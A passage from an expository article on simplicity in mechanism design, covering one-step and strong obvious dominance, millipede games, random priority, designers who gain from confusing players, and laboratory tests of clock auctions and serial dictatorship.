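One step of foresight is enough for single-item auctions and other binary problems, where each player ends up in or out. Pycia and Troyan prove that every personal-clock auction is one-step simple (OSS). Whenever a player's price gets worse, she can take her fallback, so planning to continue now and leave at the next opportunity never leaves her worse off. Li had shown that every OSP mechanism for these problems amounts to a personal-clock auction, so a designer loses nothing by requiring OSS instead of OSP. The objection about chess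 therefore has little force against the clock auction, unless bidders can't rely on themselves to make even their next move as planned.

### Millipede games

Without money, OSP allows much stranger mechanisms. Pycia and Troyan show that each of them is equivalent to a millipede game. On her turn, a player in this game can clinch one of the outcomes on offer, which means she gets it for certain and leaves. She may also be able to pass and wait for something better. Her best strategy is greedy. She takes her favourite of the outcomes still possible if it is on offer, and otherwise passes.

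A game of this kind has at most one way to pass at each turn. Suppose there were two, one that might lead to the bicycle and one that might lead to the radio, with neither prize guaranteed. A player who likes the bicycle best and the radio second would have no clearly best choice, because trying for the bicycle might leave her with something worse than the radio, and trying for the radio means giving up the bicycle. To protect players who pass, the rules must also ensure that if an outcome a player has never been able to clinch stops being possible, she can at that point clinch everything she turned down before.

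That protection can come very late. In an example with two players and 100 objects, the first player can take object 1 immediately. Suppose she likes object 100 best and object 1 second. She should pass, but she may then have to choose among objects worse than object 1 for many turns before she can take object 1 or something better. Passing is obviously dominant, but she has to look many turns ahead to see this.

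One-step simplicity excludes this game. The millipede games that remain are monotonic, meaning that if a player passes, then at her next turn she can clinch either everything she could clinch before or everything that was possible but not yet on offer. A designer can explain such a game one turn at a time, by telling the player what she may take now and promising that her next choice will be no worse.

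In a small monotonic game from the same article, Ann, Ben and Carol divide a bicycle, a radio and a lamp. Ann may take the bicycle or the radio, or pass. If she takes something, Ben picks from the other two objects and Carol gets the last. If Ann passes, Ben may take the radio or pass too. If he takes the radio, Ann gets the lamp and Carol gets the bicycle. If he passes, Carol takes any object she likes. If she takes the lamp, Ann chooses between the bicycle and the radio, and Ben gets the other one. If Carol takes the bicycle or the radio, Ann gets the lamp and Ben gets what is left.

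Suppose Ann likes the lamp best, then the bicycle, then the radio, and the bicycle is the best item she can take now. If she passes, planning to take the bicycle if she has to choose again, she gets either the lamp or the bicycle. Passing is therefore one-step dominant, because she does at least as well as she would by taking the bicycle now. It isn't strongly obviously dominant, because a player who can't be sure of her next choice might pass now and choose the radio later.

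### Why SOSP leaves each player one choice

Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *Supplement to "A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design"*, prove that under SOSP, only a player's first move on any path through the game can affect her own outcome. She may have to move again, but her later moves can affect only other players' outcomes.

The reason is that each answer is judged by the worst outcome that could follow it, even if Ann could avoid that outcome through her own later choices. Suppose Ann could end up with any of the three objects, and one of her answers leaves both the bicycle and the radio open, while only a different answer leads to the lamp. If Ann's type ranks the bicycle first, the lamp second and the radio third, neither answer is strongly obviously dominant. The first could end in the radio, which she likes less than the lamp, and the second leads to the lamp, which she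 likes less than the bicycle. The other ways of leaving several outcomes open fail for similar reasons. When three or more outcomes are possible, each answer must therefore settle what Ann gets, which means that she picks from a menu. The proof assumes that her type may rank the outcomes in any order, except where everyone would agree, as with paying less for the same thing.

When only two outcomes are possible, the designer has a little more freedom and can let Ann either clinch one of them or pass and leave the choice between the two to the others. The unanimous vote on the playground has this form, since each person may veto the playground or leave the decision to the others. Nobody needs to be asked twice, because only people who prefer the playground decline to veto it.

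Pycia and Troyan call mechanisms of this form sequential choice mechanisms, and prove that every SOSP mechanism is equivalent to one. The designer approaches people one at a time, and each person's menu may depend on a random draw at the start and on earlier people's choices. When money is involved, the menu lists goods with prices. Pycia and Troyan offer this as an explanation of why posted prices are so common, and note that eBay, which began as an auction site, moved largely to posted prices in the 2000s. The move fits their explanation, but it could equally reflect other advantages of posted prices, such as a quicker sale.

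### What the stricter standard costs

A seller who must meet SOSP can no longer guarantee that the bicycle goes to the person who values it most. Suppose Ann and Ben each value it at $4, $7, $10 or $13, and the seller approaches Ann first. Ann has two relevant outcomes, getting the bicycle at some price or getting nothing. She can either choose between them outright, or clinch one and otherwise pass.

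If Ann values the bicycle at $7, she should get it when Ben values it at $4 but not when he values it at $10. If she values it at $10, she should get it when his value is $7 but not when it is $13. The right outcome depends on Ben's value in both cases, so Ann has to pass, and the rules give her only one way to pass. At $4 she could safely clinch getting nothing, and at $13 she could safely clinch the bicycle, but the rules can let her clinch only one of these outcomes, so she must also pass for at least one of these values. If she passes at $13, she gives the same answer as at $7, although a Ben who values the bicycle at $10 should get it when her value is $7 and not when it is $13. If she passes at $4, she gives the same answer as at $10, although a Ben who values it at $7 should get it when her value is $4 and not when it is $10. A clock auction would get every case right, because Ann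 would answer again at each price.

Pycia and Troyan state this impossibility for three or more possible values, but the seller can still succeed with exactly three. Suppose the values are $4, $7 and $10. The seller asks Ann whether she would buy the bicycle for $5 if Ben declines it. If Ann says no, Ben gets it for free. If she says yes, Ben may buy it for $8, and if he refuses, Ann pays $5 for it. The bicycle never goes to the person who values it less, and every honest answer is strongly obviously dominant.

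The loss with four values is small. If each bidder's value is independent and equally likely to be any of the four, the winner values the bicycle at $10.38 on average in the clock auction and $10.19 in the best SOSP mechanism. The seller can achieve $10.19 by asking Ann the same question at $5 and then offering the bicycle to Ben at $12. Pycia and Troyan also note that SOSP mechanisms raise less revenue than the best auctions, but they cite computer science research showing that a sequence of posted prices still does reasonably well.

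SOSP mechanisms also cannot implement some rules without money. For example, the small game with the bicycle, the radio and the lamp is OSP and one-step simple, but no SOSP mechanism can reproduce its results. The first person to move in an SOSP mechanism would have to choose from everything she could possibly get, so she would always get her favourite, but none of the three people in the game is guaranteed that.

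For every *k*, Pycia and Troyan construct a rule that a designer can carry out simply if players plan *k* + 1 moves ahead, but not if they plan only *k*. When *k* is 0, the rule is to sell an item to whoever values it most, as in the bicycle example. For larger *k*, their examples involve objects that people receive for free. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, a 2024 paper written with software agents in mind, also studies how much a designer gains as players plan further ahead.

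### Random priority

In one important problem, a designer can meet the stricter standard without giving anything up. She has as many objects as people and gives each person one object, without using money. Under random priority, the designer draws an order at random, and people pick in turn from what is left. This is the OSP mechanism that Li contrasted with collecting ranked lists. It is also SOSP, since each person picks once and gets the object they pick.

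Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, prove that an OSP mechanism for this problem is efficient and symmetric if and only if it is equivalent to random priority. Efficient means that no other allocation would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Symmetric means that if two people swap both their preferences and the objects they receive, the probability of each allocation stays the same. Two mechanisms are equivalent if they give each allocation the same probability whatever people's preferences are. A designer who wants fairness and efficiency here has no reason to settle for OSP, because SOSP mechanisms can give her the same results.

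The proof starts from an OSP mechanism that is efficient but treats people unequally, and makes it symmetric by assigning the roles at random. It then pairs every assignment of roles with one order of picking that leads to the same allocation. For example, in the game with the lamp, suppose Ann ranks the objects lamp, bicycle, radio, Ben ranks them lamp, radio, bicycle, and Carol ranks them bicycle, lamp, radio. There are six ways to assign the three roles and six orders in which the three people can pick.

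| Ann gets | Ben gets | Carol gets | Role assignments with this result | Picking orders with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | radio | bicycle | 3 | 3 |
| radio | lamp | bicycle | 2 | 2 |
| bicycle | lamp | radio | 1 | 1 |

A game that no SOSP mechanism can reproduce with fixed roles becomes the same as letting people pick in random order when the roles are assigned at random.

The theorem depends on its fairness condition. Pycia and Troyan had already found other mechanisms that are efficient and SOSP and satisfy a weaker condition, which requires only that people with identical preferences have identical chances. Basteck has since characterized random priority without requiring OSP, using efficiency, the weaker fairness condition, and probabilistic monotonicity. Probabilistic monotonicity requires that if people's preferences change and an allocation does not move down in anyone's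 ranking, its probability must not fall.

The theorem took ten years to appear in a journal. Pycia and Troyan first presented it in April 2016, in a paper called *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority*, which also introduced millipede games and SOSP. *Econometrica* accepted a later version that still contained the theorem, then asked for a shorter one. The theorem took up nearly half the paper and was largely separate from the rest, so Pycia and Troyan proposed removing it, and the editor agreed. The 2023 article therefore covers planning horizons without the theorem, which came out separately, first as a working paper in 2024 and then, according to Pycia's list of publications, in *Econometrica* in 2026.

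## The view that designers can gain from confusing players

Pycia and Troyan ask how much a designer loses when her players can plan fewer moves ahead. Li and Dworczak take the players' reasoning as given and ask whether the designer should use only mechanisms the players can solve. The best of these may earn her less than a mechanism that leaves some players unsure what to do. In some settings, such a mechanism guarantees her a gain whatever the unsure players choose, but in others no confusing mechanism does.

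Li and Dworczak have revised their paper several times since 2020, most recently in March 2024. Jiangtao Li's 2025 curriculum vitae listed it as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit. The EconPapers publication list *Details about Piotr Dworczak*, last updated in September 2026, shows no journal version.

### What a player can rank

In Li and Dworczak's framework, each type of each player has a partial order over her own strategies, which is a ranking that may be incomplete. It places one strategy below another if she can see that it is worse, and leaves them unordered if she can't compare them. A strategy is undominated for a type if no other strategy ranks above it, and *U*(*θ*) is the set of undominated strategies of type *θ*. Li and Dworczak assume that each type picks a strategy from this set but assume nothing about how she picks it,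 whereas earlier work on useful complexity, by Glazer and Rubinstein and by Jakobsen, specifies how players reason.

A type is strategically confused if her set contains at least two strategies that are not equivalent for her. A mechanism is complex if it confuses at least one type of one player, and simple if it confuses nobody.

The partial order can represent many levels of reasoning. If players can compare only worst cases with best cases, as in Li's test, the simple mechanisms are the OSP ones. Players who can also reason contingently can rank more pairs of strategies, so every strategy-proof mechanism is simple for them. For players who can't plan their own later moves, only SOSP mechanisms are simple. The order can also reflect limits on computation, or the way a designer words the rules. It may express only what the designer is willing to assume about a player, rather than how she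 actually thinks.

A designer who knows the probability of each combination of types can calculate her expected payoff once she knows which strategy each type will pick. A simple mechanism gives her a single expected payoff, while a complex mechanism Γ gives her a range, *V*(Γ), from the payoff she expects if types pick the strategies worst for her to the payoff she expects if they pick the best. In the sealed second-price auction for the bicycle, bidders without contingent reasoning can rule out almost no bids up to the $15 limit, so the seller's revenue could be anything from almost nothing to $15.

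Li and Dworczak compare mechanisms by comparing these ranges. A mechanism Γ′ strongly dominates Γ if

max *V*(Γ) < min *V*(Γ′).

It weakly dominates Γ if

max *V*(Γ) ≤ min *V*(Γ′) and max *V*(Γ) < max *V*(Γ′).

Γ is usually taken to be the best simple mechanism, so max *V*(Γ) is the designer's expected payoff from it. If a complex mechanism strongly dominates Γ, the designer earns more from the complex one even when every confused player picks the strategy that is worst for her. This still holds if she has underestimated the players, because players who reason better than she assumed rule out more strategies, which cannot lower the lowest payoff she might get.

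### A platform for two traders

The designer of a trading platform wants to earn as much as possible from a trade between Ann and Ben. Either of them can buy or sell one unit of an asset, and the platform holds no stock, so one can sell only if the other buys. The asset is worth 0 or 2/3 to Ann, and 1/3 or 1 to Ben. Each person's two values are equally likely, but their values tend to be low together or high together. Ann's value is 0 and Ben's is 1/3 with probability 2/5, and they are 2/3 and 1 with probability 2/5. The other two combinations have probability 1/10 each. Whoever buys pays the price plus a fee of 1/3 to the platform.

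In the best OSP mechanism, the designer first asks Ann whether she will sell at a price of 0. If Ann refuses, the designer asks Ben whether he will sell at 1/3. If he refuses too, nobody trades.

When Ann's value is 0, selling at 0 gives her a payoff of 0. If she refuses, either Ben sells and she pays 2/3 for an asset worth nothing to her, or there is no trade. Refusing can't give her more than 0, so selling is obviously dominant. When her value is 2/3, selling at 0 would lose her 2/3, so she refuses, and at worst she buys the asset for what it is worth to her. Ben sells if his value is 1/3 and refuses if it is 1. The platform collects its fee of 1/3 unless the values are 2/3 and 1. Trade therefore occurs with probability 3/5, and the expected profit is 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. Li and Dworczak use linear programming to confirm that no OSP mechanism earns more.

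One profitable trade doesn't happen under this mechanism. When the asset is worth 2/3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, she could sell it to him for 2/3 and he could afford the fee. The designer can make this trade possible by adding a third step. If Ann and Ben have both refused, the designer asks Ann whether she will sell at 2/3. But if Ann's value is 0, the third step gives her a reason to refuse the first offer. Selling at once brings her 0, while holding out brings her 2/3 if Ben refuses to sell and −2/3 if he sells. Neither choice is obviously better, so the mechanism is complex. Everyone else still has an obviously dominant strategy.

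| Ann's value | Ben's value | Probability | Best OSP mechanism | With the third step, if a confused Ann sells at once | With the third step, if a confused Ann holds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/5 | Ann sells at 0 | Ann sells at 0 | Ben sells at 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/10 | Ann sells at 0 | Ann sells at 0 | Ann sells at 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/10 | Ben sells at 1/3 | Ben sells at 1/3 | Ben sells at 1/3 |
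| 2/3 | 1 | 2/5 | no trade | Ann sells at 2/3 | Ann sells at 2/3 |
| Expected profit | | | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The third step guarantees a trade, so the platform earns 1/3 whatever Ann does when she is confused. The complex mechanism strongly dominates the best OSP mechanism.

Whether Ann should hold out depends on Ben's value, so better reasoning about contingencies would not clear up her confusion. In the 2020 version of their paper, Li and Dworczak calculate that the best strategy-proof mechanism earns 4/15, which is more than 1/5 but less than 1/3. They also note that the complex mechanism earns 1/3 regardless of how likely each combination of values is.

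### Leaving one type confused

Requiring simplicity hurts the designer here because the mechanism has to be simple for every type, including types that matter little to her. Li and Dworczak illustrate this with a vote. Suppose Ann and Ben must decide whether an empty lot becomes allotments (*a*), a bandstand (*b*) or a café (*c*). Each gets 1 from their first choice, 1/2 from their second and 0 from their third, and for each person all six rankings are equally likely. The designer cares about whichever of them ends up worse off, and she dislikes risk. Her payoff is *v*(min(*u*₁, *u*₂)), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are Ann's and Ben's payoffs and *v* is an increasing, strictly concave function, so going from 0 to 1/2 is worth more to her than going from 1/2 to 1.

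The best OSP mechanism is dictatorship, where Ann picks an option. In the complex mechanism, Ann picks a menu and Ben picks an option from it. The menus are {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *c*}.

If Ann likes *a* or *b* best, she can get it for certain. If she ranks the options *c*, *a*, *b*, she should pick {*a*, *c*}, because even its worse outcome is as good for her as the menu {*a*}. But if she ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, she is confused, because {*a*, *c*} might give her either her favourite or her least favourite, while {*b*} gives her her second choice.

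| Ann's ranking | Dictatorship | Menus, if Ben prefers *a* to *c* | Menus, if Ben prefers *c* to *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* or *acb* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| *bac* or *bca* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| *cab* | *c* | *a* | *c* |
| *cba*, picking {*a*, *c*} | *c* | *a* | *c* |
| *cba*, picking {*b*} | *c* | *b* | *b* |

The designer gains when Ann's ranking is *cab* and Ben likes the café least. Dictatorship would give Ben nothing, whereas the menus lead to allotments, which give each of them at least 1/2. The outcome at *cba* can reduce this gain but can't cancel it. If the confused type picks {*a*, *c*}, the designer's expected payoff is higher than under dictatorship by [*v*(1/2) − *v*(0)]/36. If the confused type picks {*b*}, it is higher by [4*v*(1/2) − 2*v*(1) − 2*v*(0)]/36, which is positive because *v* is strictly concave. For example, if *v* takes the values 0, 0.7 and 1, dictatorship gives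 the designer 0.567, and the menus give her 0.586 or 0.589. The gain is small, and a risk-neutral designer would gain nothing if the confused type picked {*b*}.

If nobody ever ranked the options *cba*, the menus would be a simple mechanism. But no mechanism that is simple for all six types gives the other five the same outcomes as the menus. Li and Dworczak generalize this with the property of accommodating additional types. An environment has this property if the designer can replace any mechanism that is simple when one type is left out with one that is simple for every type and gives the remaining types the same outcomes. Their Proposition 1 states that if the property fails, there is some designer goal for which a complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one.

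The proof starts with a mechanism that is simple without the troublesome type but that the designer cannot extend to include that type while keeping it simple. Her payoff is 1 when the other types get the outcomes of this mechanism, and 0 otherwise. Her payoff doesn't depend on what the troublesome type does, so she can leave that type confused and still get 1. No simple mechanism that includes the troublesome type can match this, since none gives the other types those outcomes.

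We can learn little about real designers from a goal invented for a proof, but a variant of the result holds for whatever goal the designer has, provided the troublesome type is rare enough. For example, the median rule for options on a line is strategy-proof only under restricted preferences. A designer who wants a rule that is strategy-proof for every conceivable voter and allows at least three results has to choose dictatorship, even if almost all voters have preferences that suit the median rule. Suppose the median rule is worth 0.1 more to her than dictatorship when all voters are of the ordinary kind, and at most 1 less when some are not. She should still prefer the median rule as long as fewer than one election in eleven includes an unusual voter.

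### Confusing a single player

With one player and no randomness, the property always holds, because a new type can choose among the strategies already on offer. But Li and Dworczak show that a designer can gain by using a coin flip to confuse a single player, provided the player thinks about each side of the coin separately and doesn't weigh them by probability. Single players also face chance in AI oversight, when a fallible judge scores an AI system's answers.

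In their example, the player has three equally likely types, *u*, *m* and *d*. The six outcomes are *U*, *U*′, *M*, *M*′, *D* and *D*′. The designer gets 1 if the outcome's letter, primed or not, matches the player's type, and −1 otherwise. The player chooses a row, and a fair coin selects the column.

| Strategy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *U* | *D*′ |
| 2 | *M* | *U*′ |
| 3 | *D* | *M*′ |

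Type *u* ranks the outcomes *M*, *U*, *D*′, *D*, *M*′, *U*′, from best to worst. Strategy 1 gives her her second or third choice, and strategy 2 her first or last. Strategy 3 gives her her fourth or fifth choice, so she can rule it out. She can't choose between strategies 1 and 2, but each leads to *U* or *U*′ on one side of the coin, so the designer's average payoff is 0 either way. The other two types' rankings put them in the same position.

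The best simple mechanism gives the designer only −1/3, which she can get by always choosing the same outcome. To do better, she would have to match at least two types. Each type ranks her own primed outcome last, so both would have to get their unprimed outcomes. But *u* prefers *M* to *U*, *m* prefers *D* to *M*, and *d* prefers *U* to *D*, so in any pair one type would claim to be the other. Randomness helps the designer even though it can't raise her payoff from the best OSP mechanism.

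### A ceiling on what confusion can guarantee

Li and Dworczak also give conditions under which no complex mechanism strongly dominates the best simple one. In a simple mechanism, no type may want to copy any other type. Suppose the designer instead arranges each player's types in a tree, in which every type except the root points to one other type, and requires only that each type not want to copy the type it points to. With fewer requirements, she can do at least as well as in any simple mechanism.

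The designer's best payoff in this easier problem is also a ceiling on what any complex mechanism can guarantee. Suppose the root type in a complex mechanism plays one of its undominated strategies. For a type that points to the root, that strategy is either undominated too or worse than some undominated strategy that the type can recognize as better. Suppose the type plays the root's strategy in the first case and the better one in the second, and that the same rule applies through the rest of the tree. Then every type plays an undominated strategy and no type wants to copy the one it points to, so the designer's payoff can't be above the ceiling. This payoff is in *V*(Γ), so min *V*(Γ) can't be above the ceiling either. Therefore, if the best simple mechanism reaches the ceiling for some choice of trees, no mechanism strongly dominates it (Proposition 2). The argument builds on a result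 by Yamashita about players who avoid ordinary dominated strategies.

For example, suppose a seller offers a bicycle to one buyer, Ann, who is equally likely to value it at $4 or $10. A price of $10 earns the seller $5 on average, and a price of $4 earns $4. Let the $10 type point to the $4 type, and require that the $4 type be willing to take part. If the $4 type gets the bicycle with probability *q*, she pays at most 4*q* on average. The $10 type could copy her and gain at least 6*q*, so the seller can charge the $10 type at most 10 − 6*q*. Average revenue is then at most (4*q* + 10 − 6*q*)/2 = 5 − *q*, which never exceeds $5. A posted price of $10 already earns that much, so no scheme, however confusing, can guarantee the seller more.

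The same holds for single-item auctions when the distribution of bidders' values meets a standard condition called regularity. The strategy-proof auction with the highest revenue reaches the ceiling. If a clock auction with a minimum price can implement it, it is also the best OSP mechanism, and no complex mechanism strongly dominates it. An auctioneer may still hope to profit from confused bidders, but has no guarantee of doing so.

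### Willingness to take part

These results depend on what it takes to get players to participate. In a simple mechanism, each type's best strategy must be better than staying away. For confused types, who have several strategies they can't rule out, Li and Dworczak distinguish two conditions. A mechanism gives partial incentives to participate if every type has at least one undominated strategy that she can see is better than staying away. It gives full incentives if all of every type's undominated strategies are better than staying away.

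Partial incentives are enough if players decide at the start whether to take part and can't leave later. Full incentives are the appropriate condition if players can leave at any point, even after choosing a strategy. The result on auctions holds under either condition.

The complex trading platform gives only partial incentives. When the asset is worth 0 to Ann, she can take part safely by selling at once, but she may also hold out and lose 2/3. The platform includes the first offer to make her willing to join, since she would stay away if her only strategy were the risky one of waiting for the last offer. It still earns its fee if she joins and then waits.

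If the designer must give full incentives, the guaranteed gain disappears. Li and Dworczak let Ann's type with value 0 point to her type with value 2/3, and Ben's type with value 1 point to his type with value 1/3, and require every type to be willing to take part. Then no mechanism that players could leave at any time can guarantee the platform more than 1/5, which is what the best OSP mechanism earns.

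### Gains that may not come

Weak dominance is a less demanding condition. It requires that the complex mechanism never give the designer less than the best simple one, and that it give her more under some choices by confused players. Li and Dworczak find that weak dominance is common, because a designer can often add an option that benefits her if anyone takes it and otherwise changes nothing.

The main example is jump bidding. Suppose the seller in the bicycle clock auction lets bidders raise the price themselves. The price is $3, and Ann, who values the bicycle at $10, considers jumping to $8. If Ben then quits, she wins and gains $2. Her usual plan of staying until the price reaches $10 might gain her nothing. Without contingent reasoning, she can't rule out that jumping is better, so the auction is no longer OSP.

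If Ben's value is $5, the jump makes Ann pay $8 instead of $5. If his value is $9, he stays in at $8, and she pays $9 with or without the jump. If his value is $13, she loses either way. The jump never helps Ann or hurts the seller. If Ben's value is equally likely to be anything from $3 to $13, the jump adds $1.25 to the seller's average revenue, all of it paid by Ann. In their 2020 version, Li and Dworczak note that the same change works in every personal-clock auction run for revenue. Jump bids are common in real auctions, though when bidders are unsure what the item is worth, a jump may also intimidate rivals.

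In a more extreme example, the seller offers Ann a bet alongside the ordinary auction, using a coin with a 1% chance of landing heads. She wins $1,000 on heads and loses $1,000 on tails. If Ann considers each outcome without weighing its probability, she can't rule out accepting, because heads would bring her more than any auction could. If she accepts, the seller gains $980 on average, and raising the stakes increases this gain without limit. If she declines, the auction goes ahead as usual.

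Even if Ann does weigh the coin's outcomes by their probabilities, the seller can replace the coin with Ben, who chooses whether Ann wins or loses the $1,000. The seller pays Ben a small amount to make her lose. Anyone who considers Ben's incentives can see what he will choose, but the designer doesn't assume that Ann considers them.

Both bets can leave Ann with a loss, so they give only partial incentives to participate. Li and Dworczak show that weak dominance is still possible under full incentives when there are at least two bidders whose values come from the same distribution. Suppose values are whole dollars and the highest possible value is $15. The seller offers Ann the bicycle outright for either $14.99 or $15. Ben chooses which price she pays, and the seller pays him a very small amount to choose $15. Only a bidder with a value of $15 could be tempted, and she never loses by accepting,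 but she gives up her chance to pay much less in the ordinary auction. The construction fails only when the seller could do no better than offer the bicycle to each bidder in turn at $15.

Posted prices are harder to improve on by confusing players. If a seller has one buyer, and one simple mechanism is strictly the best for revenue, that mechanism amounts to a posted price. Li and Dworczak prove that no complex mechanism with full incentives to participate weakly dominates it, so any such mechanism that sometimes earns more than the posted price must sometimes earn less. One simple mechanism is almost always strictly best. An exception is when the buyer's value is equally likely to be $1 or $2, since either price then earns $1 on average. In that case, some confusing menu never earns less than $1 and may earn more.

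This support for posted prices depends on how well the buyer reasons. In their 2021 version, Li and Dworczak report that it holds for buyers who can reason contingently and for those who can only compare worst cases with best cases. It doesn't hold for buyers who can't plan their own later moves. A seller can gain by adding confusing options for these buyers, even though Pycia and Troyan argue that posted prices suit them particularly well.

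How much weak dominance matters depends on what the designer expects confused players to do. If she is sure they will always pick what is worst for her, she has no reason to prefer the weakly dominating mechanism. *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024) uses a similar criterion for designers who are unsure which of several scenarios they face. There, one mechanism dominates another if it does at least as well in every plausible scenario and better in at least one.

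### The objection that this is exploitation

A seller who adds a rigged bet to an auction in the hope that someone will take it is exploiting her customers, and many people would regard that as a reason against the mechanism. Li and Dworczak discuss two related criticisms. The first is that nobody would accept such a bet. Li and Dworczak reply that they built it to keep the proof short and that subtler constructions may exist. They add that sellers often do offer poor options in the hope that some customers won't recognize them as poor, and that the designer loses nothing if nobody is fooled. The second criticism is that some players can lose money, and they respond by pointing to the mechanisms that give full incentives to participate.

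These replies support the claim that a designer can gain from confusing players, but they do not show that doing so is fair. In *More robust models for real life answers*, Singapore Management University's profile of him, Jiangtao Li says that designers aim to maximize their own utility, so they may not need to care whether a mechanism is simple. He thinks it is enough that the players are willing to take part and that the system achieves what the designer wants. But under partial incentives, being willing to take part does little to protect players. When the asset is worth 0 to Ann, Ben's value is 1/3 with probability 4/5, so holding out for the last offer loses her 2/5 on average. She may join because she sees the safe option and then hold out instead.

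However, a designer can sometimes gain from confusing a player without making that player worse off. If Ann sells at once, she is just as well off as in the OSP mechanism, and the platform's extra profit comes from a worthwhile trade that the OSP mechanism would have blocked. In the vote on the empty lot, the designer wants to protect whichever person is worse off, though the type she leaves confused may lose as a result.

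In an example from the 2020 version of the paper, the designer aims only to increase the total gains from trade. A seller and a buyer can trade at a fixed price of $9, and the designer lets the seller lower it to $6. A seller who values the item at $2 can't tell whether to lower the price, because she should if the buyer would pay $7 but not if the buyer would pay $12. Whatever she decides, every trade that would have happened at $9 still happens, and there may be others. Neither side ever trades at a loss. The objection therefore applies fully to the rigged bet and to jump bids, where the designer gains exactly what the confused player loses, but hardly at all to this example.

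Confusing players can also have drawbacks that the framework leaves out. In his survey, Li describes Li and Dworczak's paper as a critique of only one reason for simplicity, that the designer can predict play. Li and Dworczak had written in 2020 that they did not mean to criticize simplicity in general, and that they had not counted the mental effort or money that players spend on a complex mechanism. These drawbacks could outweigh a gain like the 0.02 in the voting example if the designer cares about them or needs the same players to come back.

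The size of the gain also depends on what confused players do. Li and Dworczak propose an experiment that would compare the clock auction with a version that allows jump bids. If bidders rarely made jump bids, the seller would gain little from allowing them.

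## How people and language models play these mechanisms

If obvious strategies help, players should make fewer mistakes in OSP mechanisms than in other strategy-proof ones. Li tested this in the laboratory when he proposed the theory. He compared pairs of strategy-proof mechanisms that should lead to the same outcome, with only one mechanism in each pair being OSP.

### Sealed bids and rising prices

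In August 2015, Li recruited 144 students at Ohio State University and put them in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of a clock auction in which they could see how many bidders were left. Each subject's value for the prize was a number between $10 and $110 shared by the whole group, plus a private adjustment of up to $20. Subjects knew only their own total. The shared number kept the values in a group close together, so even a subject with a very low value had a reason to bid carefully. Subjects earned more if they made larger profits, and the instructions didn't mention dominant strategies.

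Each group then played ten rounds of a variant of its auction, in which the computer drew a hidden amount between $0 and $3. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if her bid beat the second-highest by more than this amount, and she paid the second-highest bid plus the hidden amount. In the clock version, the price kept rising by the hidden amount after the last rival had quit, and the remaining bidder won if she stayed in until it stopped. Bidding one's value, or staying in until the price reaches it, is still the dominant strategy. Few subjects are likely to have seen such an auction before, so familiarity can't explain any advantage the clock has here.

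Li measured error as the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is the difference between the actual closing price and the closing price if everyone had played their dominant strategy.

| Auction | Rounds | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Variant | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
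| Variant | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

In theory, the winner of a standard auction makes a profit of about $4, which is less than the average error with sealed bids. Closing prices fell within $2 of the prediction more often with the clock than with sealed bids, by 31 percentage points in the standard auctions and 28 in the variants. Subjects got better at the standard sealed auction with practice but still did worse than those who had a clock. These figures don't show what share of subjects played the dominant strategy, because a mistaken bid doesn't always change the price.

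### Ranked lists and taking turns

In the last part of the experiment, each group divided four cash prizes worth between $0 and $1.25, again for ten rounds. Every subject saw the prizes and received a priority score. In half of the groups, subjects submitted ranked lists and the computer processed the lists in order of priority. In the other half, subjects took turns picking a prize. The dominant strategy is to choose more money over less.

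When subjects submitted ranked lists of prizes, 36 percent of games ended in a different outcome from the one dominant strategies would have produced, compared with 7 percent when subjects took turns choosing. Subjects made mistakes in 29 percent of the lists, most often by ranking the second-largest prize above the largest. The computer skips prizes that are already taken, so ranking the largest prize first does not waste a choice, but subjects who made this mistake may have thought it would if others had priority.

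In 2017, at a referee's suggestion, Li repeated this comparison with higher stakes, having 404 new subjects play a single round for prizes of up to $15. The rates were almost the same as before, at 40 percent for lists and 8 percent for turns. A third of the subjects who submitted lists made a mistake, which cost them $2.30 on average.

Some other explanations don't fit these results well. In the dictatorship game, the four prizes add up to the same total however people choose, so generosity or spite should affect it differently from an auction, yet the OSP version did better in both. Extra time to think can't explain the dictatorship results, since subjects had 90 seconds to submit a list, while a whole game of taking turns lasted about 40 seconds. Li also simulated a standard model in which players make random errors but make costly ones less often. It predicted larger errors with a clock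 than with sealed bids, the opposite of what he found.

### What causes the gain

Besides making the best strategy obvious, a clock auction lets bidders watch the price rise and make many small decisions instead of one large one. In Li's clock auctions, bidders also saw how many rivals were left. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the Clock*, introduced these changes separately. They added a passive clock to Li's design, where subjects submit sealed bids and then watch a clock that uses those bids to determine the outcome. Subjects make no choices while they watch, so the game is still a sealed-bid auction and isn't OSP.

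Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, reports the results as shares of the gap between the sealed auction and a clock auction in which bidders see their rivals quit. The passive clock closed about half of the gap. Letting bidders decide at each price closed another 12 percent, though this effect was not statistically significant. Showing them when rivals quit closed almost 40 percent.

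The change that makes the auction OSP accounts for only the 12 percent. A clock auction is OSP whether or not bidders see each other leave, but a passive clock is never OSP. OSP correctly predicts which of the two auctions people play better, but this experiment suggests that most of the gain has other causes.

This reading calls for caution. The 12 percent measures only what the decisions add once bidders can see the prices, because a designer can't let bidders decide price by price without showing them the prices. Subjects may also have learned from the passive clock between rounds, for example by seeing the price pass their value while their bid was still active. Zhang discusses learning from feedback as another possible explanation.

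The serial dictatorships have no clock, so a visible price can't explain the gap between 36 and 7 percent. But subjects who choose in turn can see which prizes are left, unlike subjects who submit a list, so this comparison also mixes the effect of an obvious choice with the effect of extra information.

Taking turns meets both the OSP and SOSP standards, so testing it doesn't separate the two. To find out whether planning ahead causes mistakes, an experimenter would have to compare an OSP mechanism that requires planning with an SOSP mechanism that leads to the same outcomes. The clock auction can't be used for this because it has no SOSP equivalent when there are four or more possible values.

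### Comparing neighbouring strategies

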